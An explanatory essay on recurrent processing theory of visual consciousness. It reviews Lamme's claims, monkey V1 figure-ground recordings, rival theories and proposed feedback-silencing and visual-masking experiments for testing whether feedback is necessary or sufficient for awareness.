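# Testing Recurrent Processing Theories of Consciousness by Disrupting Feedback and Measuring Integration, Continuity and Stability

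## What recurrent processing theory claims

Recurrent processing theory (RPT) is a theory of how the brain produces conscious experience, particularly visual experience. Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam, based it on recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys and on experiments with human observers. When an image reaches the eye, activity first passes from lower to higher areas of the visual cortex, and shortly afterwards the higher areas send signals back to the lower ones. Lamme proposes that the first pass is unconscious, however much of the image it identifies, and that conscious vision begins with the return signals. Researchers test this proposal by interrupting the return signals in people, animals or computer models and measuring what changes.

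### From V1 to the frontal lobes

When a photograph of a face appears on a screen, most of the signal from the viewer's eyes enters the cortex at the primary visual cortex, or V1. Each V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. Activity then passes up a hierarchy of visual areas and on towards the areas that prepare movements. This first pass is called the feedforward sweep. Lamme, in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), estimated that it takes about 10 milliseconds (ms) per level and 100 to 150 ms for the whole brain.

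The sweep also extracts a lot of information about the stimulus. From their first spikes, neurons along the way are selective for motion, depth, colour or shape, and some are selective for faces. Koenig and He, in *Beyond the Feedforward Model*, cite human recordings from which researchers could decode an object's category as early as 150 ms after it appeared. So the brain may already contain a signal for "face" when, on Lamme's view, the person has not yet seen anything.

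Two other kinds of connection then change how the early neurons respond. Lateral connections link neurons within one area, and feedback connections run from a higher area to a lower one. Recurrent processing is the signalling along both. A V1 neuron at first responds only to the texture in its own patch, but with recurrent processing its response comes to depend on whether that texture belongs to an object or to the background. Koenig and He describe recordings from macaque V1 in which this change is visible across the cortical layers. Early activity is strongest in the middle layers, where input from earlier stages of visual processing arrives, and later activity reflects feedback into the superficial and deep layers.

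Lamme restated the theory in 2025 in his contribution to *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues), which grew out of a public debate between proponents of rival theories. He distinguishes four stages.

| Stage | What happens | Approximate time after the image appears | Status in RPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow feedforward sweep | Visual areas extract features such as orientation, colour and motion | Up to 100 ms | Unconscious |
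| Deep feedforward sweep | Activity reaches frontal areas that prepare actions | 150 to 200 ms | Unconscious |
| Local recurrence | Higher and lower visual areas exchange signals, and features group into objects | From about 100 ms in monkey V1; about 200 ms in Lamme's 2025 outline | Conscious |
| Global recurrence | The exchange extends to frontal and parietal areas and supports working memory and report | After local recurrence; Lamme gives no figure | Conscious and reportable |

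These times are approximate, and the borders between the stages are even less exact. In 2006 Lamme estimated that the sweep reaches frontal cortex in 150 ms at most, but in 2025 he put it at about 200 ms. The stages also overlap. Kozuch, in *A new low*, a philosophical defence of the theory, notes that recurrence begins in each area shortly after the sweep arrives, so V1 can receive feedback from nearby areas while the sweep is still on its way to the frontal lobes. Williford and von der Heydt (2016), in *Figure-Ground Organization in Visual Cortex for Natural Scenes*, found neurons in macaque V2, the area one step above V1, that signalled which side of a contour belonged to the object. This signal emerged within 70 ms of the image appearing, only about 30 ms after the neurons first responded. It depends on context from well outside the receptive field, yet it occurs during the period that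 most outlines assign to the sweep. A response at 80 ms is therefore hard to classify as feedforward or recurrent by its latency alone.

### The claim and its parts

Lamme wrote in 2025 that local recurrence "might already be sufficient for us to have a conscious visual percept". In 2006 he had gone further, suggesting that scientists could define consciousness as recurrent processing, although he added that he was advocating the approach and would not insist on that definition. These statements contain several separate claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

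The theory's least contested claim is that recurrence is necessary for conscious experience. If the brain processes a stimulus only in the feedforward sweep, there is no experience of it. Lamme's evidence is that high-level neurons respond to faces and objects in anaesthetised animals, and that stimuli observers cannot see still activate high-level visual areas and even frontal ones. *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* proposes instead that feedforward activity in one layer of V1 reflects what we see, and that feedback from higher areas reflects what we think about it.

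"Necessary" is also ambiguous. Recurrence might be an enabling condition, required for an experience to occur in the way that blood flow is, or it might be the process that the experience consists in. Lamme's 2006 definition commits him to the second reading, but an experiment in which vision fails when feedback fails is compatible with both.

The claim that recurrence is also sufficient for consciousness is much stronger. The essay *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* gives the bluntest version, that a system is phenomenally conscious if and only if it feeds information back from later stages of processing to earlier ones. Read literally, this would make a great many devices conscious. Kozuch's more defensible version is that recurrent loops within visual cortex are necessary and sufficient for visual consciousness given certain background conditions, which probably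 include the right kind of brainstem activity. Lamme adds that the interactions must be "of sufficient strength" but does not say how strong. This leaves some room to argue that any recurrence found in someone who reports seeing nothing was too weak to produce consciousness.

RPT's most distinctive claim is that local recurrence is enough for conscious experience. Visual areas exchanging signals with one another would produce an experience even if frontal and parietal areas were not involved, and even if the person did not attend to the stimulus, remember it or report it. On this view, global recurrence adds only the ability to use the experience.

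Kozuch also distinguishes a Processing Claim (recurrence is essential) from a Locational Claim (the loop must run between V1 and a higher visual area). He restricts both to simple visual content such as hue, shape and motion, because it is unclear which areas would have to form the loop for more complex experiences, such as recognising a dog. Someone who saw colours without a working V1 would refute the Locational Claim but not the Processing Claim.

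### Phenomenal and access consciousness

The local claim depends on a distinction that the philosopher Ned Block introduced in 1995. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to have an experience. Access consciousness is the availability of information for report, reasoning and the flexible control of behaviour. Lamme attributes phenomenal consciousness to local recurrence and access consciousness to global recurrence. In *Challenges for theories of consciousness*, Lamme (2018) asks whether visual consciousness is "the seeing or the knowing that you see".

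Lamme opened his 2006 argument for separating experience from verbal report with split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the fibres between the hemispheres. These patients deny seeing an object in the left half of the visual field, because the hemisphere that processes it cannot speak, but many can draw the object with the left hand. Accepting the denial means treating speech rather than drawing as the test of experience, and nothing in the experiment justifies that choice.

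Lamme also relies on memory experiments. People who see an array of objects twice, with one item changed, usually miss the change. But if a cue marks that item between the two displays, they can identify what was there. Lamme concludes that they experienced the whole first array in detail, and that the second array then overwrote it. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* reports that Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues interpret this kind of result differently. They argue that because people can attend to any item they like, they wrongly believe they were experiencing all of them.

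*Concepts of visual consciousness* raises a deeper difficulty about evidence. The paper accepts that recurrence may well be necessary for consciousness but objects that there is no clear way to test whether recurrence is sufficient, because if a person's denial does not count against an unreported experience, the only sign of that experience is the recurrence itself. Lamme's answer is to give neural evidence the same weight as behaviour. Report and recurrence agree in clear cases, such as a plainly visible object or a deeply masked one. Scientists can then ask which ingredient of the clear cases matters for consciousness and apply the answer to unclear ones, much as zoologists came to class dolphins as mammals despite their appearance. Lamme thinks the ingredient is recurrence, partly because frontal neurons can be active without awareness, and partly because recurrence keeps connected neurons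 active at the same time, which is the condition under which synapses change and learning occurs. This seems a reasonable way to choose between definitions, but it would not persuade someone who thinks that an experience nobody can access is a contradiction in terms.

Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) come close to that position in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*. They argue that phenomenal content and access are both necessary for consciousness and that neither is a kind of consciousness on its own. Local recurrence might then organise visual information into a form that someone could experience, but the information would remain unconscious until other systems gained access to it. If they are right, RPT describes only the part of the mechanism that produces phenomenal content.

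### Late activity in monkey V1

The theory began with experiments on visual texture in the 1990s, in which Lamme and his colleagues showed awake monkeys a square patch of short line segments on a background of segments at the opposite orientation, and recorded from neurons in V1. The receptive fields were about one degree across and the figures about four times as wide, so a neuron in the middle of the figure received the same local input as it would from a matching piece of background, and any difference in its response had to come from context. Later work has also used identical local elements for figure and ground, including *Gestalt laws enhance the representation of figures over backgrounds*, which reports recordings from 111 sites in V1 and 75 in the mid-level area V4.

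In the original experiments, the same V1 neurons signalled different things over time. According to the summary in *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing*, they were tuned to line orientation about 40 ms after the display appeared, to the boundaries of the square about 40 ms later, and to the figure as distinct from its background about 40 ms after that. The last phase interested Lamme because it looked like a trace of perceptual organisation in an area that had registered the lines about 80 ms earlier.

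Two findings then tied it to consciousness. *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia* (Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse, 1998) reported that anesthesia suppresses the V1 activity that distinguishes a figure from its background. *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex* (2001) found that V1 activity later than 100 ms was selectively weaker when monkeys missed a figure than when they detected it.

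The 2001 experiment had a second part, which Lamme credits with inspiring the local claim. The monkeys reported a figure by moving their eyes. When the experimenters added more catch trials, on which there was no figure, the monkeys became more reluctant to respond. The late V1 signal then also appeared on trials where they failed to report a figure that was present. Lamme took the signal to track the percept and the eye movement to track a later decision about it. A critic could equally take the signal as recurrence without perception, since the recordings are consistent with both interpretations.

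### Why the correlation is not enough

In all these recordings, the experimenters inferred feedback from the lateness of the signal rather than measuring it directly. The signal could also be late because lateral connections within V1 take time to carry context across the visual field. *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership* describes a computer model without feedback whose responses rise for figures and fall for backgrounds, as they do in monkeys. The model's figure signal starts about three times sooner at high contrast than at low contrast, in line with the tendency in real visual systems. A human study, *The Time Course of Segmentation and Cue-Selectivity in the Human Visual Cortex*, found late responses in V1 after earlier ones in higher areas, but called the pattern "only suggestive of feedback" because nobody had shown that one response depended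 on the other. *Topographic signatures of global object perception in human visual cortex* treats the source of such signals as an open question.

Even if the late signal comes from feedback, it may match the monkey's report because both have a common cause. Supèr, van der Togt and colleagues (2003), in *Internal State of Monkey Primary Visual Cortex (V1) Predicts Figure–Ground Perception*, linked the monkey's success to the state of V1. A receptive state could strengthen the late activity and also improve detection, without either causing the other. Alternatively, the monkey could see the figure by some other means and then attend to it, and that attention could boost V1 activity.

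Anaesthesia and surgery are imprecise interventions. Anaesthetics change far more than feedback, and their effects differ. *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches* reports weak figure-ground signals in V4, with a latency of 79 ms, in monkeys given fentanyl, a painkiller that left them conscious. The earlier V1 study used isoflurane, which causes unconsciousness. The contrast fits RPT, but the two studies also recorded from different areas. Surgery is more informative about the source of the figure signal. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry* reports that after the visual areas beyond V1 were removed, V1 neurons kept their selectivity for orientation and boundaries but lost the figure signal. However, the surgery removes the higher areas along with their feedback, so any later loss of sight could be due to either.

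To support the argument, an experiment must stop the return signal while sparing the feedforward sweep and leaving the higher areas working, and then measure perception. Light-controlled silencing in mice comes closest. *Figure-ground perception in the awake mouse* (Schnabel, Bossens and colleagues, 2018) provided a basis for such experiments by showing that mice can detect figures of this kind and that their V1 neurons respond more strongly to them.

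### What rival theories predict

Global neuronal workspace theory, which Dehaene defends, holds that consciousness consists in sharing information across the brain. A stimulus becomes conscious when it triggers "ignition", a sudden and self-sustaining burst of activity in a network that includes prefrontal and parietal cortex and broadcasts the content to other systems. Removing feedback within visual cortex should abolish experience only if it prevents ignition, so a feedforward signal strong enough to ignite the network might still produce a conscious percept. Kozuch points out that some versions of the theory also require recurrence in visual areas. Like RPT, these versions predict that experience would vanish without that feedback. The two theories conflict more clearly when visual feedback is intact but ignition fails. RPT then implies an experience without report, whereas Dehaene calls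 this state "preconscious".

Integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi originated, identifies an experience with the cause-effect structure of a physical system, roughly the pattern of ways in which its parts can influence one another. Like RPT, it allows visual experience without frontal involvement. But under IIT experience depends on what the connections can do, whereas under RPT it depends on the signals they actually carry. Under IIT, disabling feedback connections should therefore change experience even if the neurons kept firing almost exactly as before, while feedback neurons that were intact but silent could still contribute to it. Proponents also link the experience of space to lattice-like networks, so some spatial experience would plausibly survive if the lateral connections did.

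Higher-order theories hold that to experience a red apple, the brain must represent the apple and also represent, in some form, that it is doing so. Most proponents attribute this second representation largely to prefrontal cortex. In "sparse" versions, the visual areas supply the content and the higher-order state tracks how reliable it is, so losing visual feedback should degrade experience to the extent that it degrades the visual representation. In "rich" versions, the higher-order state determines the experience by itself, so the experience could survive the loss of feedback if that state did. Stephen Fleming, who speaks for these theories in the debate paper by Mudrik and colleagues, adds that experiments must hold task performance constant. Changing what people experience usually also changes how well they perform, so researchers may otherwise mistake a weaker visual signal for a change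 in consciousness.

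## Writing predictions that could fail

Other theories besides RPT predict that experience disappears along with feedback. *The Role of Top-Down Modulation in Shaping Sensory Processing Across Brain States* notes that most theories of how the brain produces consciousness treat feedback as a key ingredient and feedforward processing as unconscious. In IIT, for example, a purely feedforward network has zero Φ, the theory's measure of consciousness. If vision vanished when feedback did, proponents of nearly every theory could claim the result as support. A test of RPT in particular therefore has to specify the feedback, experience and measurements in enough detail that the result could count against the theory.

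*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) describes how a theory of consciousness can fail a test. The theory uses data about a system's workings to predict what the system experiences. Researchers infer the experience separately, from reports or other behaviour, and a mismatch counts against the theory. RPT fixes neither the prediction nor the inference precisely. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026), which assesses AI systems and animals against 13 views of consciousness, classes recurrent processing theories as promising but still without worked-out necessary and sufficient conditions. Lamme is also willing to overrule the reports used to infer experience, as his use of split-brain patients shows.

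### Integration, continuity and stability

Researchers can measure several quantities that lie between recurrence and experience. One is integration, the degree to which parts of a system affect one another. They can measure it by keeping the image inside a neuron's receptive field constant, changing the image elsewhere, and seeing how much the neuron's response changes. The figure-ground signal in V1 is a measure of this kind. Another is the response to illusory contours, such as the edges of the white triangle that people see over three black circles. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* reports neurons in mouse V1 that respond to such edges even though their receptive fields contain no contrast. Researchers can also stimulate one part of the brain directly and record how far the effect spreads.

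Temporal continuity is the persistence of a stimulus representation, including after the stimulus ends. An experimenter might flash an image, train a computer program to identify it from the neural activity, and measure how long the program's accuracy stays above chance. Stability is the tendency of the representation to stay the same across moments or trials and to recover after a disturbance. Experimenters can measure it by comparing activity patterns and by timing how long a pattern takes to return after a brief disturbance. A representation can have long continuity but low stability. For example, a program trained separately at each moment might identify the image for half a second while the pattern carrying the information kept changing.

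Integration, continuity and stability are bridging constructs, which connect a claim about recurrence to something an instrument can record. RPT gives no numerical threshold for any of them, and each can change without a change in experience. Mudrik and colleagues mention generalised seizures, in which neurons fire in close synchrony while consciousness vanishes, so a measure that equates integration with synchrony would score an unconscious brain highly. They also describe "retro-cueing", in which a cue makes visible a weak stimulus that people would otherwise miss, by drawing attention to it hundreds of milliseconds later. Some trace of the stimulus must have lasted until the cue, and on Dehaene's account that trace was unconscious.

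Stability is also an unreliable guide to what a subject sees. Vasile, Oude Lohuis and colleagues (2026), in *Direct cortical feedforward and feedback pathways differentially shape visual responses*, recorded from awake mice that watched moving gratings while keeping still. V1 responses to the same grating grew or shrank with the activity of the neurons sending feedback. This does not show that the grating looked different to the mouse each time. So if a perturbation lowers a score for integration, continuity or stability, it has changed visual processing, but we need a separate measure of awareness to know whether it has changed what the subject sees.

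### The ideal experiment

The ideal test of RPT would have four steps:

1. Show a stimulus and let the feedforward sweep carry it through the visual areas.
2. Silence the feedback connections and nothing else.
3. Record from both ends of those connections to confirm that the sweep arrived intact, that the higher area still responds and that the feedback has gone.
4. Measure whether the subject is aware of the stimulus and, separately, whether the subject can discriminate it.

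If RPT is right, the subject should stop seeing the stimulus but still guess its properties better than chance.

It is hard to decide when to silence feedback. *Measuring unconscious cognition* explains why researchers regard the front of the sweep as almost free of feedback. Activity spends about 10 ms at each level, a figure that Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema drew from 48 studies, and this is roughly the interval between two spikes of one neuron. A neuron therefore has to pass the signal on with its first spike, before it has had time to take account of feedback. But this argument covers only the first spike, and local recurrence begins before the sweep has finished. By Lamme's timings, an experimenter who waited for the sweep to finish would allow 50 ms or more of local recurrence, which might be enough for an experience. It seems better to silence feedback from the start and check the sweep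 in each recorded area, counting a trial only if the first response in every one has its normal size, timing and selectivity.

Silencing a whole higher area has the same flaw as removing it surgically. *Performance in even a simple perceptual task* found that silencing the secondary visual areas of mice impaired their behaviour through the loss of activity in those areas, not only through the loss of feedback to V1. Vasile and colleagues add that cooling an area, drugging it or silencing it with light cannot separate its direct connections from indirect routes, such as those through the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. The test requires silencing the feedback fibres at their axon terminals in V1, without silencing the cell bodies in the higher area.

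*Top-down feedback controls spatial summation and response amplitude in primate visual cortex* (Nurminen, Merlin and colleagues, 2018) reports that inactivating the feedback connections from V2 to V1 enlarged the receptive fields of V1 neurons. Their responses to stimuli inside the receptive field weakened, while their responses to stimuli extending just beyond it strengthened. *Suppressing feedback signals to visual cortex abolishes attentional modulation* (Debes and Dragoi, 2023) reports the effects of silencing V4 terminals in the V1 of monkeys without altering local or feedforward input. V1 neurons responded less strongly, their activity as a group encoded the stimulus less accurately, and the effects spread back up to V4. So an experimenter who removes feedback can hope to preserve the first feedforward sweep, but not all the signals that V1 later sends forward along the same fibres.

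Direct recording matters in step 3 because a late signal may not be feedback. *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex* notes that few experiments remove V2's input to V1 directly and that most rely on timing to separate feedforward from top-down components. In the debate paper by Mudrik and colleagues, Lamme concedes that slow arousal signals from below the cortex, or parallel pathways that run at different speeds, could produce the same delay. He replies that lesion experiments in monkeys confirmed that the signals on which he based RPT came from feedback. Those experiments do not show that a late signal in a new experiment, with a different stimulus or species, is also feedback.

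In step 4, a human subject might first say which way a line tilts, guessing if necessary, and then rate how clearly it was visible. Neither answer is a pure measure of what the person sees, because a perturbation can also change their readiness to say "yes", so experimenters count false alarms as well as hits. *Context-dependent activation of V1 parvalbumin interneurons enhances visual discrimination* reports that moderate activation of inhibitory neurons in mouse V1, confined to the first 120 ms after the stimulus, raised sensitivity (d′, which combines hits and false alarms) from 3.11 to 3.45. The improvement came from false alarms, which fell from 20% to 9%, while the hit rate barely changed.

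Animals cannot rate visibility, but researchers can look for the pattern found in blindsight, in which people with damage to V1 deny seeing things they can still locate. In *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, seven mice without a left V1 appeared blind on the right side in a three-choice task, yet located targets on that side above chance in a four-choice version. The two tasks separate two kinds of performance, but calling one of them awareness is an inference from human patients.

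### A control that disrupts the feedforward input

If disrupting feedback reduces awareness, any equally large disturbance of V1 might have done the same. The control is to disrupt the feedforward input instead. RPT predicts that losing feedback impairs awareness while sparing much of the discrimination, and that losing feedforward input impairs both. The two conditions cannot be symmetrical, because weakening the feedforward input also weakens the recurrent processing that follows it, whereas an experimenter can at least try to remove feedback without affecting the initial feedforward pass.

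Feedforward and feedback perturbations matched for the number of spikes lost could still differ greatly in how much visual information they remove, because Vasile and colleagues found that spikes from the two pathways have different effects. They stimulated feedforward fibres from V1 to a higher area, PM, and feedback fibres from PM to V1. Among the neurons that the stimulation excited, feedforward input mainly added a fixed amount to the response, whereas feedback mainly multiplied it. Stimulating the feedback fibres made it easier to identify the grating from the neurons' activity, but stimulating the feedforward fibres did not.

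Dethloff raises a more abstract problem with matching the two conditions by a score of neural complexity. If the score derives from IIT's axioms, which describe experience, then the match already assumes what the experiment should test. Dethloff connects this problem to the unfolding argument, a general objection to testing theories of causal structure by behaviour. The problem depends on the choice of score, and experimenters can avoid it by varying the strength of each perturbation and comparing awareness at equal levels of discrimination. This would also meet Fleming's requirement that performance stay constant. If, at the same accuracy, visibility ratings were lower without feedback than with weakened feedforward input, RPT would have passed a demanding test.

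### Can anyone run it yet?

Dethloff claims that no current tool can let the feedforward phase finish and then selectively target feedback. The paper, which Dethloff developed in extended collaboration with an AI system, proposes no experiment of its own, so the claim needs checking against what laboratories have done.

Most of the methods needed for these tests already exist. Debes and Dragoi selectively silenced feedback terminals in monkeys, and Vasile and colleagues drove feedforward and feedback pathways separately in mice. The mouse study of inhibitory neurons intervened only in the first 120 ms, but an experimenter could also switch on a light later. In *A central and unified role of corticocortical feedback in parsing visual scenes*, Xin, Yan and Li (2025) wrote that the role of feedback had been largely speculative until then. According to the journal's summary of the paper, their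 results indicate that feedback is crucial for several figure-ground percepts. Medical Xpress (2021) had already reported a similar conclusion from a mouse experiment that used light-controlled silencing.

The feedforward control is harder in primates, because almost every pathway in their cortex has a return pathway. According to a project summary on OpenGrants, a virus that travels backwards along axons can label a pathway from its target, but it also infects cells in the target area and so labels the return pathway. The project proposes combining two viruses to solve this, and testing the method on the connection from V1 to the motion area MT in awake marmosets. *Projection-Specific Intersectional Optogenetics for Precise Excitation and Inhibition in the Marmoset Brain* (Shaw, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a method of this type. Its abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience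 News' *Decoding Complexity*, still describes the lack of reliable pathway-selective methods in primate cortex as a major unresolved challenge.

Dethloff is therefore right that nobody has run the full experiment, but probably puts too much of the blame on timing. The larger obstacle is that the precise tools work in animals, while the best measures of awareness work in people. Debes and Dragoi reported how well neurons encoded a stimulus, and Vasile and colleagues' mice only looked at gratings. Allen, Viola and colleagues (2020) could time magnetic pulses early or late and ask people what they saw (*Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness*), but a pulse affects fibres running in both directions.

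### What each result would mean

The table applies only when the recordings show whether the relevant feedback was present. Discrimination means accuracy on a forced-choice task, and it counts as unconscious only where awareness is lost.

| Relevant feedback | Awareness | Discrimination | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Lost | Kept | RPT's predicted result. It supports necessity, but rival theories that require the same feedback also fit |
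| Absent | Lost | Lost | Ambiguous. The task may depend on feedback, or the perturbation may have damaged the sweep |
| Absent | Kept | Kept | Counts against necessity for the loop under test |
| Absent | Kept | Lost | Also counts against necessity, though the feedback may supply the detail that the task requires |
| Intact | Lost | Kept | Counts against sufficiency, if the recurrence was of the specified kind and the failure was not merely one of access |
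| Intact | Lost | Lost | Could count against sufficiency, but only if the feedback still carried information about the stimulus |
| Intact | Kept | Kept | Ordinary vision, and the baseline for the other rows |
| Intact | Kept | Lost | Not a test of RPT. The subject sees something but lacks the information for the task |

If awareness survived the verified loss of the relevant feedback, the claim that feedback is necessary for awareness would be false. The feedforward account in *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* predicts that awareness would survive. When the organisers of the debate asked Lamme what would change his mind, he named conscious experience without recurrent interactions, and suggested looking for it with drugs or light-controlled silencing.

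His other answer concerned sufficiency, which fails if the specified recurrence occurs without experience. Lamme calls the challenge almost trivial if the recurrence is left unspecified, since some neurons surely go on exchanging signals in deep unconsciousness, and neurons in the spinal cord do so all the time. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) makes the same objection, that recurrence is everywhere in the brain, including in circuits that nobody associates with consciousness. Lamme accepts that RPT must say more about the nature and extent of the recurrence, and calls this the "missing ingredient problem". Mudrik and Lucia Melloni, who moderated the debate, ask whether a loop between V1 and V2 is enough or whether it must reach the high-level areas that represent objects. Until someone answers, the claim that any recurrence is sufficient looks false, and no result could refute the claim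 that the right kind of recurrence is sufficient.

An experimenter could fill the gap provisionally by measuring the strength, extent and duration of recurrence in each subject on trials when that subject plainly sees the stimulus. If recurrence matched those measurements when the same subject saw nothing, that kind of recurrence would not be sufficient for seeing. Lamme would add that the experimenter must first rule out lapses of attention or memory, which might prevent the subject from reporting an experience. This requirement is fair, but it makes some popular experiments useless as tests of sufficiency. When people fail to report an unexpected object because they are attending to something else, RPT implies that they see it, whereas workspace and higher-order theories imply that they do not. Such an experiment cannot decide between the theories unless their proponents first agree on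 how to detect an experience.

### Closing the escape routes

No single result will force a defender to give up RPT, because every test also relies on other assumptions. If awareness survived the silencing of feedback, the defender could say that the little feedback that remained was enough, that lateral connections within V1 kept up the recurrence, or that loops between other visual areas took over. The defender could also say that the measure of awareness was wrong and the subject was not aware.

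None of these replies is unreasonable, and Lamme has already made one such revision. He once held that feedback must return all the way to V1, then dropped the requirement. The replies become a problem when a defender chooses one after seeing the data. In the debate paper, Mudrik and Melloni warn that the loose connection between each theory's central idea and its biology leaves too much room for adjustment. The paper also cites earlier work showing that an experiment's methods predict which theory it will support, whatever the result. Proponents who test a theory mostly where it is likely to do well will get favourable results. In the database of 503 experiments that the paper uses, 97% of those on RPT concern the contents of consciousness, and hardly any concern the difference between being conscious and unconscious.

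Experimenters can make a failed prediction harder to explain away by fixing the assumptions in advance. For residual feedback, they can set the largest signal that will count as absent and test several levels of silencing. If awareness stayed constant as feedback fell by half and then by nine-tenths, a defender of the theory would have to maintain that the last tenth was enough to keep awareness at its full level. The defender must also say beforehand whether lateral loops alone are enough for awareness of the stimulus in question. If they are, removing feedback alone doesn't test whether recurrent processing is necessary, and the experimenters would have to silence the lateral connections too. The experimenters should list in the protocol the other areas whose loops would count and place electrodes there. Before the main experiment, they should also check that the measure of awareness registers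 plainly visible stimuli and stays low on blank trials, so that nobody can reject it merely because the result is unwelcome.

*Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics*, a published protocol for another dispute, sets out the differing predictions of three theories before the experiment begins. Mice will lick left or right to report which side the midpoint between two patches falls on, while the researchers silence V1 neurons that did not respond in the first 200 ms. If IIT is right about inactive neurons, silencing them could shift the animals' judgements. RPT could use a similar protocol, with Lamme or another defender agreeing to the wording.

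### Enabling and constitutive

Even conclusive evidence that feedback is necessary for experience would leave open whether it is constitutive, meaning that the experience consists in it, or only an enabling condition. Cutting the optic nerves abolishes sight, but nobody concludes that seeing takes place there. Feedback to V1 might similarly put visual information into the right form for some later process that is the experience itself.

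Disrupting an early stage of processing cannot decide between the theories, because it also changes every later stage. Workspace and higher-order theorists could attribute the loss of awareness to changes in the later stages that they consider essential. More precise targeting or timing would not help, because the later stages would still lose their input.

*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes a method for testing whether a brain area contributes directly to a behaviour or is only permissive, meaning that the behaviour depends on the area but the area doesn't do the relevant computation. Researchers silence the area briefly, then keep it off long enough for the animal to recover, then return to brief silencing. If brief silencing no longer impairs the recovered animal, the area was probably permissive. If the impairment returns, the area probably contributes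 directly. If the method were applied to feedback and sight recovered with the loop still off, that would be strong evidence that seeing does not consist in that loop's activity, although a defender of the theory could reply that other loops had replaced it. A lasting impairment would show less, because a structure can contribute directly to vision without being a candidate for the experience, as the retina does.

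To separate the two roles, an experiment has to leave the local loops running and block what comes after them. Fleming describes part of this test as a test of his own theory, which he says would need reformulating if researchers could inactivate the brain's higher-order representation of a stimulus and people still claimed to be aware of it. He adds that nobody yet knows which area to inactivate, because the representation may belong to a whole network. RPT faces a further difficulty because blocking the later stages may also remove the ability to report, and Lamme and Dehaene disagree about whether an unreportable state can be an experience.

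## Interrupting feedback with visual masks

The simplest way to disturb feedback in a human observer is visual masking, in which one image (the mask) makes another (the target) hard or impossible to see without changing the target itself. Theories that tie awareness to feedback rely heavily on backward masking, in which the mask follows the target.

### How a later image could spare the first pass

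Suppose a small figure flashes on a screen and a mask appears 50 ms later. Visual signals take 55 to 70 ms to reach human V1, according to *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking* (Tapia and Beck, 2014). The figure's signal arrives in V1 at about 60 ms and continues to higher visual areas. The mask's signal arrives at about 110 ms, when the figure's signal has already left V1 and feedback about the figure is starting to return. This feedback reaches neurons that are now responding to the mask. On the feedback account, the exchange between higher and lower areas then breaks down, so the observer never sees the figure.

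This account works only if the mask does not interfere with the sweep. A mask that covers the target usually hides it best when the two appear together, probably because their signals merge in the retina and early cortex. Metacontrast masking avoids most of this problem because the mask borders the target without overlapping it. It has little effect when the two images appear together, hides the target at intermediate delays and weakens at longer ones. Tapia and Beck put the strongest effect at a delay of about 50 ms, while *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* gives about 100 ms for daylight viewing. Metacontrast also works when one eye receives the target and the other the mask, so the two signals must interact beyond the retina.

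Recordings from monkeys fit the feedback account. In *Masking interrupts figure-ground signals in V1* (2002), Lamme's group showed monkeys texture figures like those in the original experiments, followed by a pattern mask. According to the summary in *Common-onset masking terminates the temporal evolution of orientation repulsion*, masks at intermediate delays weakened the figure-ground signal but left the neurons' selectivity for orientation intact. The monkeys' success at finding the figure was more closely related to the figure-ground signal than to orientation selectivity.

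A human experiment found a similar pattern with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Tapia and Beck report that when people saw the figure, its presence affected activity in three stages: one in the first 110 ms, another over the back of the head from 110 ms, and a third at 200 to 300 ms. With a mask, only the first stage remained. *Masking disrupts reentrant processing in human visual cortex* (2007) also reports that higher visual areas still responded early even though observers performed at chance.

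Behaviour also suggests that the feedforward sweep survives masking. People can judge whether a scene contains an animal even if a mask follows it by about 30 ms. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* (VanRullen, 2008) reports that the mask had essentially no effect on the first 30 ms of responses that distinguished one kind of scene from another, as if the signal from the mask never caught up with the signal from the scene.

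Researchers agree less about when a mask starts to affect brain activity. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* describes magnetic recordings in which the V1 signal changed at 100 to 120 ms on trials where people recognised the target despite the mask. But *Automatic Detection of Orientation Contrast Occurs at Early but Not Earliest Stages* found no significant effect of masking on the EEG until around 250 ms. By then, attention is also changing activity in V1. Participants in that experiment had no reason to attend to the target, which may explain the difference. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that any effect of a mask comes from interrupting the first local feedback.

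### Does the mask suppress the forward signal instead?

Bruno Breitmeyer and Leo Ganz proposed a theory of masking that didn't involve feedback. In their theory, each image sends a fast signal and a slow one through the visual system, and the mask's fast signal catches and suppresses the target's slow one. In *Visual masking*, Breitmeyer recalls that he took early recordings linking late V1 activity to visibility as confirmation of this theory. Recordings by Lamme's group later led him to question it, and in a revised model the slow signal is feedback from higher areas.

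Macknik and Martinez-Conde (2008), in *The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing*, reject both versions. When a stimulus disappears, many visual neurons fire a second burst, the after-discharge. They propose that the mask removes this burst through lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours. They argue that if this late activity were feedback triggered by the target's appearance, its timing would not depend on how long the target stayed on the screen. In monkey V1, the burst shifted in time with the target's disappearance. In 25 human observers, masking peaked when the mask ended about 100 ms after the target, whatever the interval between their onsets.

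This is good evidence that after-discharges depend on the end of the stimulus, but weaker evidence that Lamme's figure-ground signal is an after-discharge. That signal is the difference between the responses to a figure and to a background made of the same segments, so the after-discharges should largely cancel if the figure and background disappear together.

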